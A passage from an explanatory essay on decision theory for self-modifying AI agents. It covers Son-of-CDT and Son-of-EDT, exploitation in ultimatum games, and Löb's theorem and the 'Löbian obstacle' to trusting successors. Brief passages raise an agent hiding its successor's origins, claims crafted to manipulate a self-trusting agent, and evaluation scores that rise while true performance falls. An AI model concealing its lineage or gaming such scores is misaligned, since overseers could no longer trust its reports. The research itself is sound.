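Either of two small changes to the story would remove the loss. If the agent could have rewritten itself at 5am, the rewrite would have affected both scans, so the agent would have installed one-boxing against both predictors. It would do the same at 7am if its later self could not tell the predictors apart. That later self would have to treat them alike, and one-boxing twice is worth $998,000 more than two-boxing twice, whatever q is.

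Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the moment of the rewrite as having "magical significance" for the successor. The successor's descendants all inherit this cutoff. If the rewrite happens at 7am and Son-of-CDT builds another agent at noon, the new agent will still one-box against anyone who learned about its lineage after 7am and two-box against anyone whose information is older.

The same boundary appears in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Son-of-CDT cooperates with a copy of itself made after 7am and defects against one made before. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each player and mutual defection 1. A CDT agent that can rewrite itself before the copying installs cooperation, and each copy gets 2. If the copies can rewrite themselves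 only afterwards, neither does, because each treats the other's choice as independent of its own, even though both run the same program. Both defect, and each gets 1.

### Which parts of UDT would a CDT agent choose?

In *Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification*, Demski (2015) separates two claims made by the early proponents of timeless and updateless decision theory. They claimed that an agent should decide without updating, and that it should compare actions by logical counterfactuals, asking what would follow if its decision procedure had a different output. An agent could accept either claim without the other.

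A CDT agent that rewrites itself at 7am would choose to stop updating, but only from that moment on. If Omega has not yet examined it or tossed the coin, the agent will make sure that its later self pays in the counterfactual mugging. However, it decides this using the probabilities it has at 7am, after updating on everything it has seen so far. If it had learned at 6:30 that the coin had already landed tails, it would see no gain in paying and would install a rule that refuses, whereas a UDT agent would still pay.

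Soares and Fallenstein use a "retro blackmail" case to show that a CDT agent would not adopt logical counterfactuals in general. A researcher has a copy of a wealthy agent's original program. He can release a virus that will cost him and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million. Being cautious, he will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. After he obtains the program, but before he decides whether to release the virus, the agent can rewrite itself to refuse payment. An agent disposed to do this would be safe, because the researcher could work out from the original program that it would rewrite itself.

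A CDT agent doesn't take the opportunity to rewrite itself. The researcher's decision depends on how a simulated copy of the original program behaves, and the agent believes that its own choice has no effect on the copy. If the copy rewrites itself to refuse payment, the agent is safe whether or not it does the same. If the copy doesn't, the researcher will release the virus, and paying $100 million is better than losing $150 million. An agent certain that the copy would leave itself unchanged might pay $49 million to avoid being altered, since it would expect the alteration to cost it $50 million. An earlier opportunity would not help, because the researcher bases his prediction on the program as it was before any rewrite.

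Demski argues that an agent would come to accept logical counterfactuals as well. In Demski's example, Omega would offer Sandy bets at favourable odds on remote digits of π, which neither of them can yet calculate, but only if it predicts that she will pay when she loses, because it cannot force her to. Sandy no longer updates on ordinary observations, but she still improves her estimate of the best policy as she works out more mathematics. If a digit went against her, she could prove that she could not have won. Paying would then look like a pure loss and she would refuse, so Omega never offers her a bet. If Sandy foresees this, she will want to change how she treats mathematical discoveries.

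Demski admits that the example leaves Sandy's decision procedure vague, and that Omega may be imposing its own notion of a counterfactual on her. The more general argument is that an agent which keeps revising its estimate of the best policy will sometimes go back on its plans, so it would prefer to decide in advance how to respond to each possible discovery. This is a good reason to extend updatelessness to mathematics. But Sandy gains from the change only because Omega has not yet predicted her, and a CDT agent can recognise that gain by ordinary causal reasoning. The example gives it no reason to believe that a scan made at 6am depends on what it does at 7am.

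Son-of-CDT therefore often behaves as though it used logical counterfactuals, although the CDT agent that made it never did. It one-boxes against the 8am predictor even though the box is already full and taking the extra $1,000 would have no bad effects. Soares and Fallenstein describe its rule without mentioning logic: it always does what would have been best according to the causal model its maker had at the moment of the rewrite.

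### Is the 7am description right?

In Arbital's summary, Son-of-CDT uses logical decision theory (LDT) for correlations formed after 7am and CDT for those formed before. LDT is a family of theories, including UDT and FDT, whose followers choose as if they controlled the output of their own decision procedure. Arbital presents the summary as what logical decision theorists generally think, not as a theorem, and some people have objected to it.

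One critic imagined a CDT agent that wants as many paperclips as possible and can hand control to a successor. It can choose a successor that fits Arbital's description or one that always follows LDT. Both would share the agent's goal, but the LDT successor would collect more resources from predictors whose information predates the handover. The critic argued that the agent would choose the LDT successor because it would make more paperclips.

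The critic expects the agent to choose by the actual winnings in the table, but a CDT agent chooses by its own calculation, in which one-boxing against the 6am predictor always costs $1,000. Someone made essentially this reply, and the critic conceded that they had assumed Omega would revise its prediction once the successor existed. That assumption turns the 6am predictor into an 8am predictor, and the two descriptions then match.

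Another objection is that the best successor depends on which problems the agent expects to face. If it thought someone was about to give a fortune to any agent that always chooses the alphabetically first option, it would turn itself into such an agent. So Arbital's description can hold only for fair problems, which reward agents for what they do or would do, not for how they think. For those problems it seems right, though it can be no more precise than the available accounts of logical counterfactuals.

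### Can others exploit every descendant of a CDT agent?

In a 2018 exchange with Michael Cohen, Yudkowsky argued that an agent that starts from CDT could lose nearly everything it stood to gain from dealing with others, which would matter much more than a few losses to predictors with old information. Cohen had put the probability above 99% that a superintelligent AI would turn out well for humanity if it had the right goals and began as a CDT agent. He knew that such a system would soon stop using CDT, but trusted whatever it chose to become.

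Yudkowsky's argument uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of $10 and the other accepts or rejects it. A rejection leaves both with nothing. Suppose a CDT agent makes the proposal to an LDT agent that understands how CDT agents reason and has adopted a policy of rejecting any offer below $9.99. The CDT agent regards this policy as a fact it cannot change. Offering $9.99 leaves it with one cent and offering less leaves it with nothing, so it offers $9.99. The LDT agent adopted the policy because it foresaw this.

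According to Yudkowsky, the CDT agent can't protect itself by first building a successor that never offers more than $5, because the LDT agent has already worked out what sort of successor a CDT agent would build and will reject offers below $9.99 from that successor too. The CDT agent again treats this policy as independent of its choice. It concludes that a successor that never offers more than $5 would earn nothing and one that offers $9.99 would earn a cent, so it builds the second kind. That successor also treats the LDT agent's policy as independent of its own design decisions, so it builds another agent that offers $9.99, and the weakness passes from each generation to the next.

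The argument depends on the LDT agent choosing its policy without examining the successor. If the LDT agent inspected the successor first, the CDT agent could cause it to back down by building a stubborn successor, just as the CDT agent can cause the 8am predictor to fill the box. The LDT agent in Yudkowsky's argument is more like the 6am predictor, except that it needs no scan because it can work out what any CDT agent would do.

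Cohen replied that Son-of-CDT "could be literally anything", depending on the adversaries that the CDT agent expects. A CDT agent can create many kinds of agent that share its goals, and it will create a kind that future LDT agents would treat fairly, if there is one. If there is none, LDT agents must be penalising every agent that comes into existence after a CDT agent has existed. Cohen thought it was too late to avoid that penalty, since at least one human has already followed CDT. Cohen also asked whether an LDT system would deserve the same treatment if its builder had an ancestor who followed CDT. Yudkowsky answered that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm that CDT agents would converge on, and that it is as easy to exploit as CDT.

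If the LDT agent penalises agents merely for their ancestry, the problem is no longer fair, and an equally arbitrary rule could penalise LDT agents. Yudkowsky's argument still works if the LDT agent instead penalises only agents that it predicts will give in. But the LDT agent must then predict the successor's behaviour accurately, and the CDT agent must not be able to causally influence the LDT agent's policy.

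Another commenter asked how the LDT agent would know where the successor came from. A CDT agent would see the advantage of hiding its successor's history, or of making the successor appear to have always followed LDT. In an older discussion, someone suggested that a sufficiently powerful agent might infer the laws of physics and the universe's initial state, then simulate history up to when the other agent's makers wrote its program. Others objected that truly random events would spoil the simulation, and that even a complete one would not tell the agent which part of the universe it was in. Hiding might therefore work in many cases, but it can't help against an opponent that already has the original program.

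Cohen's last reply was that the first superintelligent system might gain such a lead that no rival capable of exploiting it could ever arise. Cohen argued that the system would have to prevent such rivals anyway for the outcome to count as a lasting success, and that once it could, a better decision theory would add nothing. Cohen acknowledged that relying on this reply would concede a good deal. The agent may still be exploitable, and the reply depends on nobody being there to exploit it. Yudkowsky allowed that people could plausibly get away with using CDT in the first such system if it did a limited task, thought only about things close to it in space, time and probability, and was not free to modify itself.

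Even on Yudkowsky's assumptions, it is unclear how much better an LDT agent would do against its own kind. Arbital observes that two such agents might each commit to demanding $9 and both go home with nothing, and that no one has yet derived a solution from first principles. One proposal is to accept unfair offers only some of the time. An agent that considers $5 fair could accept a smaller offer of q dollars with probability

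p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01

A responder using this rule would accept a $4 offer about 83% of the time. The proposer would keep $6 each time the offer was accepted, for an average of about $4.99, slightly less than the $5 from a fair offer. A proposer that knew this would have no reason to offer less than $5, while agents with slightly different ideas of fairness could still usually reach a deal. A CDT agent could install this rule in a successor that opponents were going to examine, but a CDT agent that had already received an unfair offer would accept it.

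### Son-of-EDT

An EDT agent would also replace its theory, but the replacement has a different boundary. At 7am, it treats its choice of rule as evidence about the 6am scan, because a predictor that never errs must have foreseen whichever rule the agent installs. It therefore ranks the four rules by the actual winnings in the table, chooses to one-box against both predictors, and wins $2,000,000.

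Rewriting also removes EDT's weakness in the scandal case, where the investor pays $100 million because refusing would be bad news. Before any message arrives, an EDT investor can compare the two policies. If its policy is to pay, it loses $100 million in the 99.6% of cases with no scandal and $150 million in the other 0.4%, an expected loss of $100.2 million. If its policy is to refuse, the researcher writes only when there is a scandal, and the expected loss is $0.6 million. The investor therefore commits to refusing. An EDT agent that can commit only after reading the message will still pay.

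Son-of-EDT is limited by what its maker knew when it did the rewrite. The maker can treat a past prediction as open as long as it doesn't know the result, but it can't do the same with anything it has already observed. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* accepts this limit and says that an agent that can commit itself before the counterfactual mugging should commit to paying, but an agent "born into" the problem need not pay. The essay argues that once the coin has landed tails, the world in which it landed heads doesn't exist, and the agent has no reason to decide as if it were still waiting for the toss. A UDT agent would pay whether or not it could commit beforehand.

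A 2025 essay, *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, suggests that this may be an advantage of Son-of-EDT. A UDT agent may have to honour commitments it would have made when it knew almost nothing, possibly even before it existed, so a badly mistaken prior could mislead it forever. Son-of-EDT uses everything its maker knew at the time of the rewrite, including any mathematics the maker had worked out. According to the essay, Son-of-EDT should succeed in the problems its maker anticipated and rarely do worse than UDT, except perhaps in problems that began around the time of its creation.

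This advantage disappears if the agent rewrites itself too soon. An EDT agent that can modify itself as soon as it starts running may do so while it knows almost nothing, and its commitments will then be about as uninformed as those of UDT. But if it waits, each new observation reduces the range of problems it can still prepare for. A CDT agent has a stronger reason to hurry, because its successor will act as if it cannot influence any predictor that examined the agent before the rewrite. According to the essay, EDT also does not tile, so later versions of the agent may want to make further changes, and after a series of increasingly strange ones the agent could end up with a policy that nobody understands. Demski and colleagues have obtained basic tiling results for several versions of UDT.

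### Is it enough to trust the original agent?

Garrabrant has made two complaints about relying on "Son of X", the agent that X would turn itself into. It is opaque, because predicting what it will do requires working out what that agent is, then how it would behave, and it is less familiar than X. It is also unmotivated, because people's reasons for liking X aren't reasons for liking its successor, and anyone who had good independent reasons for liking the successor would probably have given it its own name.

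Arbital makes a similar complaint about Son-of-CDT. A defender of CDT needs one theory of rational choice and another, more complicated theory of the algorithm that a rational agent would force on its future self. Arbital compares this to a theory of knowledge that recommends weighing the evidence for every claim except those made by Fred from accounting, which one should always believe. But Arbital also concedes that a theory can be simple and stable without being right. Always choosing the alphabetically first option is a simple rule, and an agent that follows it would keep it, since "Alphabetical Decision Theory" comes before its rivals in the alphabet.

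Paul Christiano replied to Garrabrant that the successor, Son of X, needs no separate analysis. If we trust X's decisions, we should trust its decision to replace itself, and if we don't trust them, we are in trouble anyway. He agreed that Son of X is an unsatisfying object of study, but did not see why that made building X a mistake. He thought starting from a poor decision theory would do some harm, but that other problems in building safe AI systems were far more pressing.

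This answers the complaint about opacity well. We rarely check every later consequence of a decision by someone we trust, and rewriting oneself is one decision among many. It is less convincing as a reason to trust a CDT agent with this decision. An agent can be reliable about medicine, engineering and its own finances and still go wrong whenever others have already predicted what it will do, and those are the cases in which its successor inherits the error. Christiano could accept this and still think such cases are too rare to worry about, so the disagreement is largely about how often they will arise.

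The 7am rewrite illustrates Soares and Fallenstein's warning that self-modifying agents would not by default converge on satisfactory decision procedures. They use "optimization target" to mean an agent's preferences and its way of working out what would happen if it acted differently. An intelligent agent has a strong incentive to get better at hitting its current target, but no comparable incentive to adopt a different one. The CDT agent calculates that the rule it installs at 7am is $1,000 better than a rule of one-boxing against both predictors, so getting better at that calculation would only make it more certain of its choice. To choose a better rule, it would have to be open to arguments that the calculation itself was wrong, and CDT gives it no reason to act on them.

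## What do Gödel's and Löb's theorems stop an agent from proving about itself?

The agent that rewrote itself at 7am could judge each of its four rules by working out what the rule would do. An agent can't judge a successor this way if the successor will go on to reason for itself, because the agent would have to anticipate conclusions the successor hasn't reached yet. The agent needs a general reason to trust the successor's reasoning. If it insists on a proof, theorems by the logicians Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb limit what it can prove, whichever decision theory it follows.

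### Provability and Gödel's second theorem

A formal system consists of a precise language, a set of axioms, and rules for deriving new statements. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a computer can check it. Two standard formal systems are Peano arithmetic (PA), which deals with whole numbers, and ZFC, a theory of sets in which mathematicians can carry out nearly all their work. A system is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true.

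In 1931, Gödel expressed facts about proofs as facts about numbers by assigning a number to every statement and every proof. Whether a series of statements proves a conclusion then depends on whether a certain relation holds between two numbers, and PA can prove whether it does, much as it can prove whether one number divides another. The notation □P stands for the arithmetical statement that some number encodes a proof of P.

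This coding also lets us construct sentences that refer to themselves. One is Gödel's sentence G, which PA proves equivalent to "G has no proof". If PA proved G, it would also prove □G, because it can verify any actual proof. Since □G contradicts G, PA does not prove G if it is consistent.

PA can carry out this argument. It therefore proves "if PA is consistent, then G has no proof", and hence "if PA is consistent, then G". If it also proved that PA is consistent, it would prove G, which a consistent PA cannot do. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. It applies to ZFC and to any other system that includes enough arithmetic and has axioms that a computer can list. If such a system is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

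### Löb's theorem, step by step

Löb's theorem (1955) says that if a system proves □P → P, it already proves P.

The formula □P → P means that if P has a proof, then P is true. If PA is sound, this holds for every P, but PA can prove it only for statements that it can prove anyway. For example, PA proves "if 1 + 1 = 2 is provable, then 1 + 1 = 2", but not "if 1 + 1 = 3 is provable, then 1 + 1 = 3". PA also cannot prove the conditional for some true statements, such as the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem, a fact about patterns in finite sets that PA is too weak to prove.

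The derivation uses three properties of provability, which hold in PA and ZFC for any statements A and B:

- Necessitation: if the system proves A, it also proves □A.
- Distribution: the system proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- Introspection: the system proves □A → □□A.

It also uses a self-referential sentence L, which amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then P". The argument assumes the system proves □P → P and runs as follows.

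| Step | The system proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → P) | The construction of L |
| 2 | □L → □(□L → P) | Necessitation and distribution, from step 1 |
| 3 | □L → (□□L → □P) | Distribution, from step 2 |
| 4 | □L → □□L | Introspection |
| 5 | □L → □P | Steps 3 and 4 |
| 6 | □P → P | The assumption |
| 7 | □L → P | Steps 5 and 6 |
| 8 | L | Steps 1 and 7 |
| 9 | □L | Necessitation, from step 8 |
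| 10 | P | Steps 7 and 9 |

Up to step 5, the argument shows only that if L is provable, then P is provable. The assumption that P is true if it is provable then gives "if L is provable, then P". This is equivalent to L, so L is provable.

*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, points out that Gödel's second theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which P is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Because 0 = 1 is false, "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" means that the system is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that proved this would also prove 0 = 1.

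### An agent that acts only on proofs

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with two parts. A clever but not fully trusted "suggester" proposes an action, together with a formal proof that its expected utility is at least as high as that of a default action, such as doing nothing. A "verifier" checks the proof, and the agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the default action otherwise. If the proofs are in ZFC, anyone who believes that ZFC is sound can see that the agent will never do worse, in expectation, than its default.

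Now suppose the suggester proposes installing a successor that has the same design and also uses ZFC. The agent would like to justify this by the argument we have just used. By inspecting the successor's code, it can prove that the successor will take either its own default action, d, or some action a for which it has found a ZFC proof that a is at least as good as d. To conclude that the successor will do at least as well as d, the agent needs one more premise, for every action a:

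□(a is at least as good as d) → a is at least as good as d

By Löb's theorem, ZFC can prove this only if it already proves that no action is worse than d, the successor's default. Normally, some action is worse than the default, so the argument fails and the agent cannot approve a successor exactly as reliable as itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the "Löbian obstacle" in a 2013 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group.

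If the agent had already proved that a particular action was good, it could let the successor take that action, but then it would not need the successor's reasoning. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) draws the same conclusion from Löb's theorem, which says that a proof system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only when it can already prove the statement. The agent can't avoid the problem by leaving its code unchanged, because its later self would then be a successor using the same logic.

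The obstacle also affects the best-known design for a self-improving program, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. According to Fallenstein and Soares, the machine can't prove that a new version with the same logic is consistent, or that any rewrite is strictly better than no rewrite. The second problem arises because the machine can't rule out that its own logic is inconsistent. If it were, the unmodified machine might find a proof that uses the inconsistency and happens to recommend the best possible policy.

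### Why trust runs out

A system can prove that a weaker system is sound. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be ZFC with added axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axioms for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because the axioms of T₇ state that whatever T₆ proves is true. That successor can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent is using plain ZFC, and it cannot justify another rewrite in this way.

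Starting with a stronger theory only delays the point where the sequence of successors ends. Each generation can also prove less than the one before, although nothing about the task requires this. We would expect an agent that improves itself to get better at mathematics, or at least no worse.

If an agent's logic includes an axiom by which the agent trusts that same logic, then by Gödel's second theorem the logic is inconsistent, so it proves everything, including that any successor is safe. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the problem with an example they call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. At each moment it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing it will be in the same situation a moment later. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed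 anyway. Since it trusts its later self's proofs, it concludes that the button gets pressed in both cases and that it can do nothing now. It reasons the same way at every later moment and never presses the button.

An agent that uses plain ZFC can't complete this argument, so it presses the button. In this case the obstacle is useful. Any way around it should let an agent approve sensible successors without letting it put things off forever.

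### Trust with restrictions

One way round the obstacle is for an agent to trust its successor only about certain kinds of statement. Fallenstein constructed an infinite sequence of sound systems, each of which can prove that the next is right about any claim of the form "for every time t, some condition holds up to t", provided that a computer could check the condition for each t. An example is "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". Because the sequence never ends, an agent can justify any number of rewrites of itself. Claims about expected utility don't automatically have this form, but Fallenstein and Soares show how to put them in it if later rewards count for less and all the quantities are computable. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares 2014) gives a similar proof for agents in environments with a particular causal structure. All of these results require the agent to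 be able to prove some basic facts about its environment.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's report describes another technique, "parametric polymorphism", which lets every generation use the same system. The system has an extra symbol, κ, for an unspecified whole number, and an extra axiom: if κ is greater than zero, then whatever the system proves about κ is true of κ − 1. Suppose an agent wants nothing to go wrong for κ steps, and after one step it will hand over to a successor that acts only if it can prove that nothing will go wrong for κ steps after the handover. By the extra axiom, the agent can conclude that nothing will go wrong for κ − 1 steps after the handover. The agent has itself checked the one step before the handover, which makes κ steps. The successor can reason the same way about its own successor.

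Löb's theorem doesn't block this method because the agent can infer only a slightly weaker version of what its successor proves. When applied to a statement that doesn't mention κ, such as 0 = 1, the axiom implies that the system is consistent if κ is greater than zero, but the system cannot prove that κ is greater than zero. Someone outside the system can show that its theorems hold for every value of κ. They can therefore conclude that an agent which has proved "nothing will go wrong for κ steps" is safe for any number of steps, but the agent can't draw that conclusion. The method also works only for goals that can be divided into steps in this way.

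In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver suggests restricting the successor to thinking, while the original agent still takes all the actions. The original agent then only has to trust the successor's conclusions, a problem Weaver had already found a way to handle. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean forbidding it to rewrite certain parts of its code. The machine could then never improve those parts, even if they contained its worst mistakes.

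### Trust with probabilities

In a 2013 draft, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász replaced proof with probability. They started from Alfred Tarski's theorem, closely related to Gödel's, that a language able to express arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true". MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced the group's result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem, because a language can contain a nearly accurate description of the probabilities that an agent assigns to the language's sentences.

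An agent that knows exactly what probabilities it assigns to sentences runs into a contradiction. Yudkowsky explains why in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), a post about the draft, with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". If the agent knew that it assigned this sentence 20%, it would be certain that the sentence was true, so it should have assigned it 100%. If the agent knew that it assigned the sentence 30% or more, it would be certain that the sentence was false, so it should have assigned it zero.

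The group's reflection principle avoids the contradiction by asking for slightly less. For any sentence A and any numbers a and b:

if a < Pr(A) < b, then Pr(a < Pr(A) < b) = 1

If the probability the agent assigns to a sentence lies strictly inside a range, the agent is certain that it does, but it needn't know the exact value. It can then assign exactly 30% to Yudkowsky's sentence. It will be certain that this probability lies between 29.99% and 30.01%, but will give a 30% chance that the probability is slightly below 30% and a 70% chance that it is not below 30%. The principle also implies that if the agent gives any positive probability to Pr(A) lying between a and b, endpoints included, then Pr(A) does lie in that range.

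The group used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology, to prove that such probabilities exist. For each possible assignment of probabilities, they considered the set of all assignments that would be certain of the correct ranges for its probabilities. The theorem guarantees that at least one assignment belongs to its own set, and this assignment satisfies the principle. The proof gives no way to compute it. The principle also permits many assignments. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post showed that under some of them, an updateless agent would take a sure 5 over a gamble worth about 9.

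Yudkowsky wrote that the result did not resolve the Löbian obstacle, since nobody had worked out how a self-modifying agent would use it. Fallenstein later found that the approach allows the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as it occurs in a logic that trusts itself. An agent with almost exact self-knowledge can apparently still put off pressing the button, so avoiding Löb's theorem does not by itself give the agent a safe way to trust its successors.

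Stuart Armstrong observed that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, and the derivation of Löb's theorem suggests why. Suppose an agent "believes" whatever it considers at least 90% likely. It may then believe A, and believe that A implies B, while giving B a probability of only 80%, so distribution fails. If belief means certainty, distribution holds, but introspection can fail under the reflection principle. An agent that is certain of A is certain that its probability for A is above 99.9%, or any other figure short of 100%, but it need not be certain that this probability is exactly 100%.

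Armstrong removed one obstacle to trust but, as Demski and colleagues note, did not prove that any probabilistic agent would approve of successors like itself. Their own results give updateless agents a reason for such trust only under further assumptions. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* expresses hope for another kind of reasoner, a "heuristic estimator" that would revise its estimates in response to arguments that fall short of proof. Such an estimator would trust itself if it changed its estimate on learning that a good argument exists, without having to see the argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to rule this out, but nobody yet clearly understands how such an estimator would work.

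### Giving up introspection

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) examines logics of knowledge and belief, in which □A means that the agent knows or believes A. Most of these logics include necessitation, distribution and introspection (an agent that knows something knows that it knows it). Ahrenbach argues that a logic for humanlike agents must also allow self-referential sentences, since people can understand "if I know this sentence is true, then 1 + 1 = 2". Löb's theorem then holds for knowledge. But logics of knowledge also assume that whatever an agent knows is true, so □A → A holds for every A, and the agent ends up knowing everything, including contradictions. A standard logic of belief fails similarly, because it assumes that the agent's beliefs are consistent.

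Ahrenbach's solution is to give up introspection. In his "Löb-safe" logics, an agent can know something without knowing that it knows it, and believe something without believing that it believes it. An agent believes A only if its beliefs don't rule out that it knows A. These logics block the derivation at step 4, and Ahrenbach thinks they fit real people better than the standard logics do.

However, self-reference can make a logic of knowledge inconsistent even without introspection. Take the sentence K, "I do not know this sentence". If the agent knew K, K would be true, and so the agent would not know it. The logic therefore proves that the agent doesn't know K. But that is what K says, so the logic proves K, and by necessitation it proves that the agent knows K. This contradiction uses only necessitation and the assumption that whatever is known is true. Ahrenbach keeps both, so his logics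 are inconsistent if they really allow every self-referential sentence. The argument doesn't carry over to a logic of belief alone, since beliefs can be false.

The proposal also would not help an agent that acts on proofs in PA or ZFC. Provability in these systems satisfies introspection, so the agent can't choose to drop it. To avoid introspection, the agent would need a different standard for accepting conclusions, and Ahrenbach does not say how an agent with such a standard would evaluate a successor.

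### What the theorems leave open

Gödel's and Löb's theorems stop an agent from proving, within its own logic, that everything this logic proves is true. They do not stop it from finding, stating or adopting a decision procedure. ZFC can express the formulas for CDT, EDT and both versions of UDT. An agent that uses ZFC can work out that paying in the counterfactual mugging has an expected value of $4,950 under the prior. It can then install a rule that pays on tails and prove that the rule will do so. If the rule only looks up its action in a table, it proves nothing, so the agent does not have to trust any proofs the rule produces. The obstacle arises when the agent installs a successor that will have to work out new answers for itself.

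Even then, the agent may adopt the successor without proving it sound. Mathematicians rely on ZFC although ZFC cannot prove its own consistency, and most of them believe it is consistent for other reasons. An agent could do the same if its rules allowed it to act on such reasons. The difficulty comes from requiring a proof of soundness when the agent and its successor use the same logic.

ZFC can also prove that any particular finite set of its own axioms is consistent. An agent that reasons in ZFC could therefore approve a successor that used only such a set, and in practice a large set might be enough for everything the successor had to do. The successor would face the same obstacle when approving its own successor, so each generation would again be slightly weaker than the last.

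Löb's theorem sometimes helps an agent. In a prisoner's dilemma between two programs that can read each other's code, a program called DupocBot searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When it plays against a copy of itself, a short enough proof that it cooperates would cause it to cooperate. This implication has the form □P → P. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length to show that both copies will find the proof and cooperate if the maximum length is large enough.

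According to *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025), an agent that concludes "if I accepted this claim, it would be correct" will accept the claim. Someone could exploit the same mechanism to manipulate the agent by looking for a harmful claim that would become true if the agent accepted it. The paper's result assumes that the agent's acceptance of claims has the same three properties as provability, which is a strong assumption about anything other than a theorem prover.

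### Is the obstacle peculiar to agents that prove things?

A natural objection is that no realistic agent will insist on proofs before it acts. People make plans that depend on their own later judgement without first proving it sound. In a discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), Yudkowsky's post announcing the report on the Löbian obstacle, one commenter argued that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of a self-improving AI, so work on any one of them was very unlikely to be relevant.

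Yudkowsky agreed that the report was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work", but he defended the use of proofs because errors accumulate. If every rewrite carries an independent 1% risk of disaster, an agent that rewrites itself 100 times has only about a 37% chance of surviving. Testing each new version on sample problems leaves some risk every time. A proof adds no such risk if its axioms are true, and proofs suit computer programs because a program's behaviour on a chip is almost perfectly predictable. Fallenstein and Soares also expect self-improving systems to use formal logic when they need to be very confident about a later version's code, even if those systems reason about the rest of the world in some other way.

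Yudkowsky also compared the problem to chess, arguing that someone who can't say how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power is confused about the rules and has little hope of building a program that plays well with limited power. He replied to the commenter that a precise model is useful even if it is wrong, because researchers can then state exactly what it leaves out. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it doesn't show that agents which reason with probabilities face the obstacle, so Armstrong's point still stands against that stronger claim.

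An agent that uses proofs can't escape Löb's theorem just by considering only short ones, so limits on computing power don't remove the obstacle. This follows from the theorem behind DupocBot's cooperation. Suppose a system proves that, for all large enough k, a claim about k is true if it has a proof no longer than k. Then for large enough k, such a proof exists.

The procrastination paradox is better evidence that the problem extends beyond formal proof. It depends on an agent trusting its later self to do something that the later self can also postpone, and it also appeared in the probabilistic system. An agent that reasons with probabilities may be able to avoid the paradox, but only if its design makes it responsible for acting at some point.

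A recent theorem sets another limit that doesn't depend on how the agent reasons. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic procedure for judging proposed new versions of a program can always reach a decision, accept every improvement and reject everything else. Suppose the current program outputs 0 and a better one would output 1. Someone could propose a program that runs the procedure on its own code, then outputs 0 if the procedure accepts it and 1 if the procedure rejects it, so either decision is wrong. Letting the procedure toss coins and err up to a third of the time doesn't help, because a computer could check every possible series of tosses and find the more likely decision.

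This does not rule out a cautious agent, since a procedure that sometimes rejects real improvements can still reject every bad one. Moser and colleagues also show that an agent can reliably find improvements if it has a finite list of candidates and judges each by how it performs within a fixed time. But success on such a test may not last, as they show by constructing a series of updates in which the measured score rises every time while the true score falls.

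## Would an updateless agent keep its decision theory?

An agent that has reasoned its way from one decision theory to another can ask whether it should replace the new one too. If it should, its derivation isn't finished, and it might go through a long series of theories, or go in a circle, without ever settling on one. The derivation can end only at a theory that is reflectively stable, meaning that an agent using it would not choose to replace it.

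In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), Abram Demski calls an agent design in some sense "no good" if an agent built that way would turn itself into something else. Most existing decision theories fail this test. CDT, for example, fails it in Newcomb's problem. UDT looks more promising because it already chooses what the agent would have wanted to commit to, so it seems to have no reason to make commitments. But when Demski and colleagues wrote *Understanding Trust* in March 2025, they knew of no published theorem showing that UDT tiles. They offered three theorems, which they describe as mathematical sketches.

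### Outward behaviour and fairness

The paper treats self-modification as an action that forces the agent to take particular actions in response to other observations. Each self-modifying action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but does not modify the agent. For instance, a robot might solder a new connection into its own circuits, or pretend to so convincingly that no observer could tell.

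Suppose the robot can solder in a connection on Monday that will make it sell its stock on Tuesday. From outside, this looks the same as pretending to solder on Monday and then deciding to sell on Tuesday. Demski and colleagues call the second plan the "effective policy" of the first. The effective policy of any policy f, written eff(f), comes from replacing each self-modifying action with a pretended one, filling in the actions the modification would have forced, and repeating until no self-modification remains. The paper assumes that this always produces exactly one policy, which rules out endless loops of modifications and pairs of modifications that would force different actions in response to the same observation.

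Theorem 1 concerns UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once. It needs one assumption, policy fairness: if two policies have the same effective policy, they have the same expected utility. The proof is short. Let f be any policy that includes self-modification. Since eff(f) includes none, it is its own effective policy:

eff(eff(f)) = eff(f)

So f and eff(f) have the same effective policy, and by policy fairness

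E[U | π = f] = E[U | π = eff(f)]

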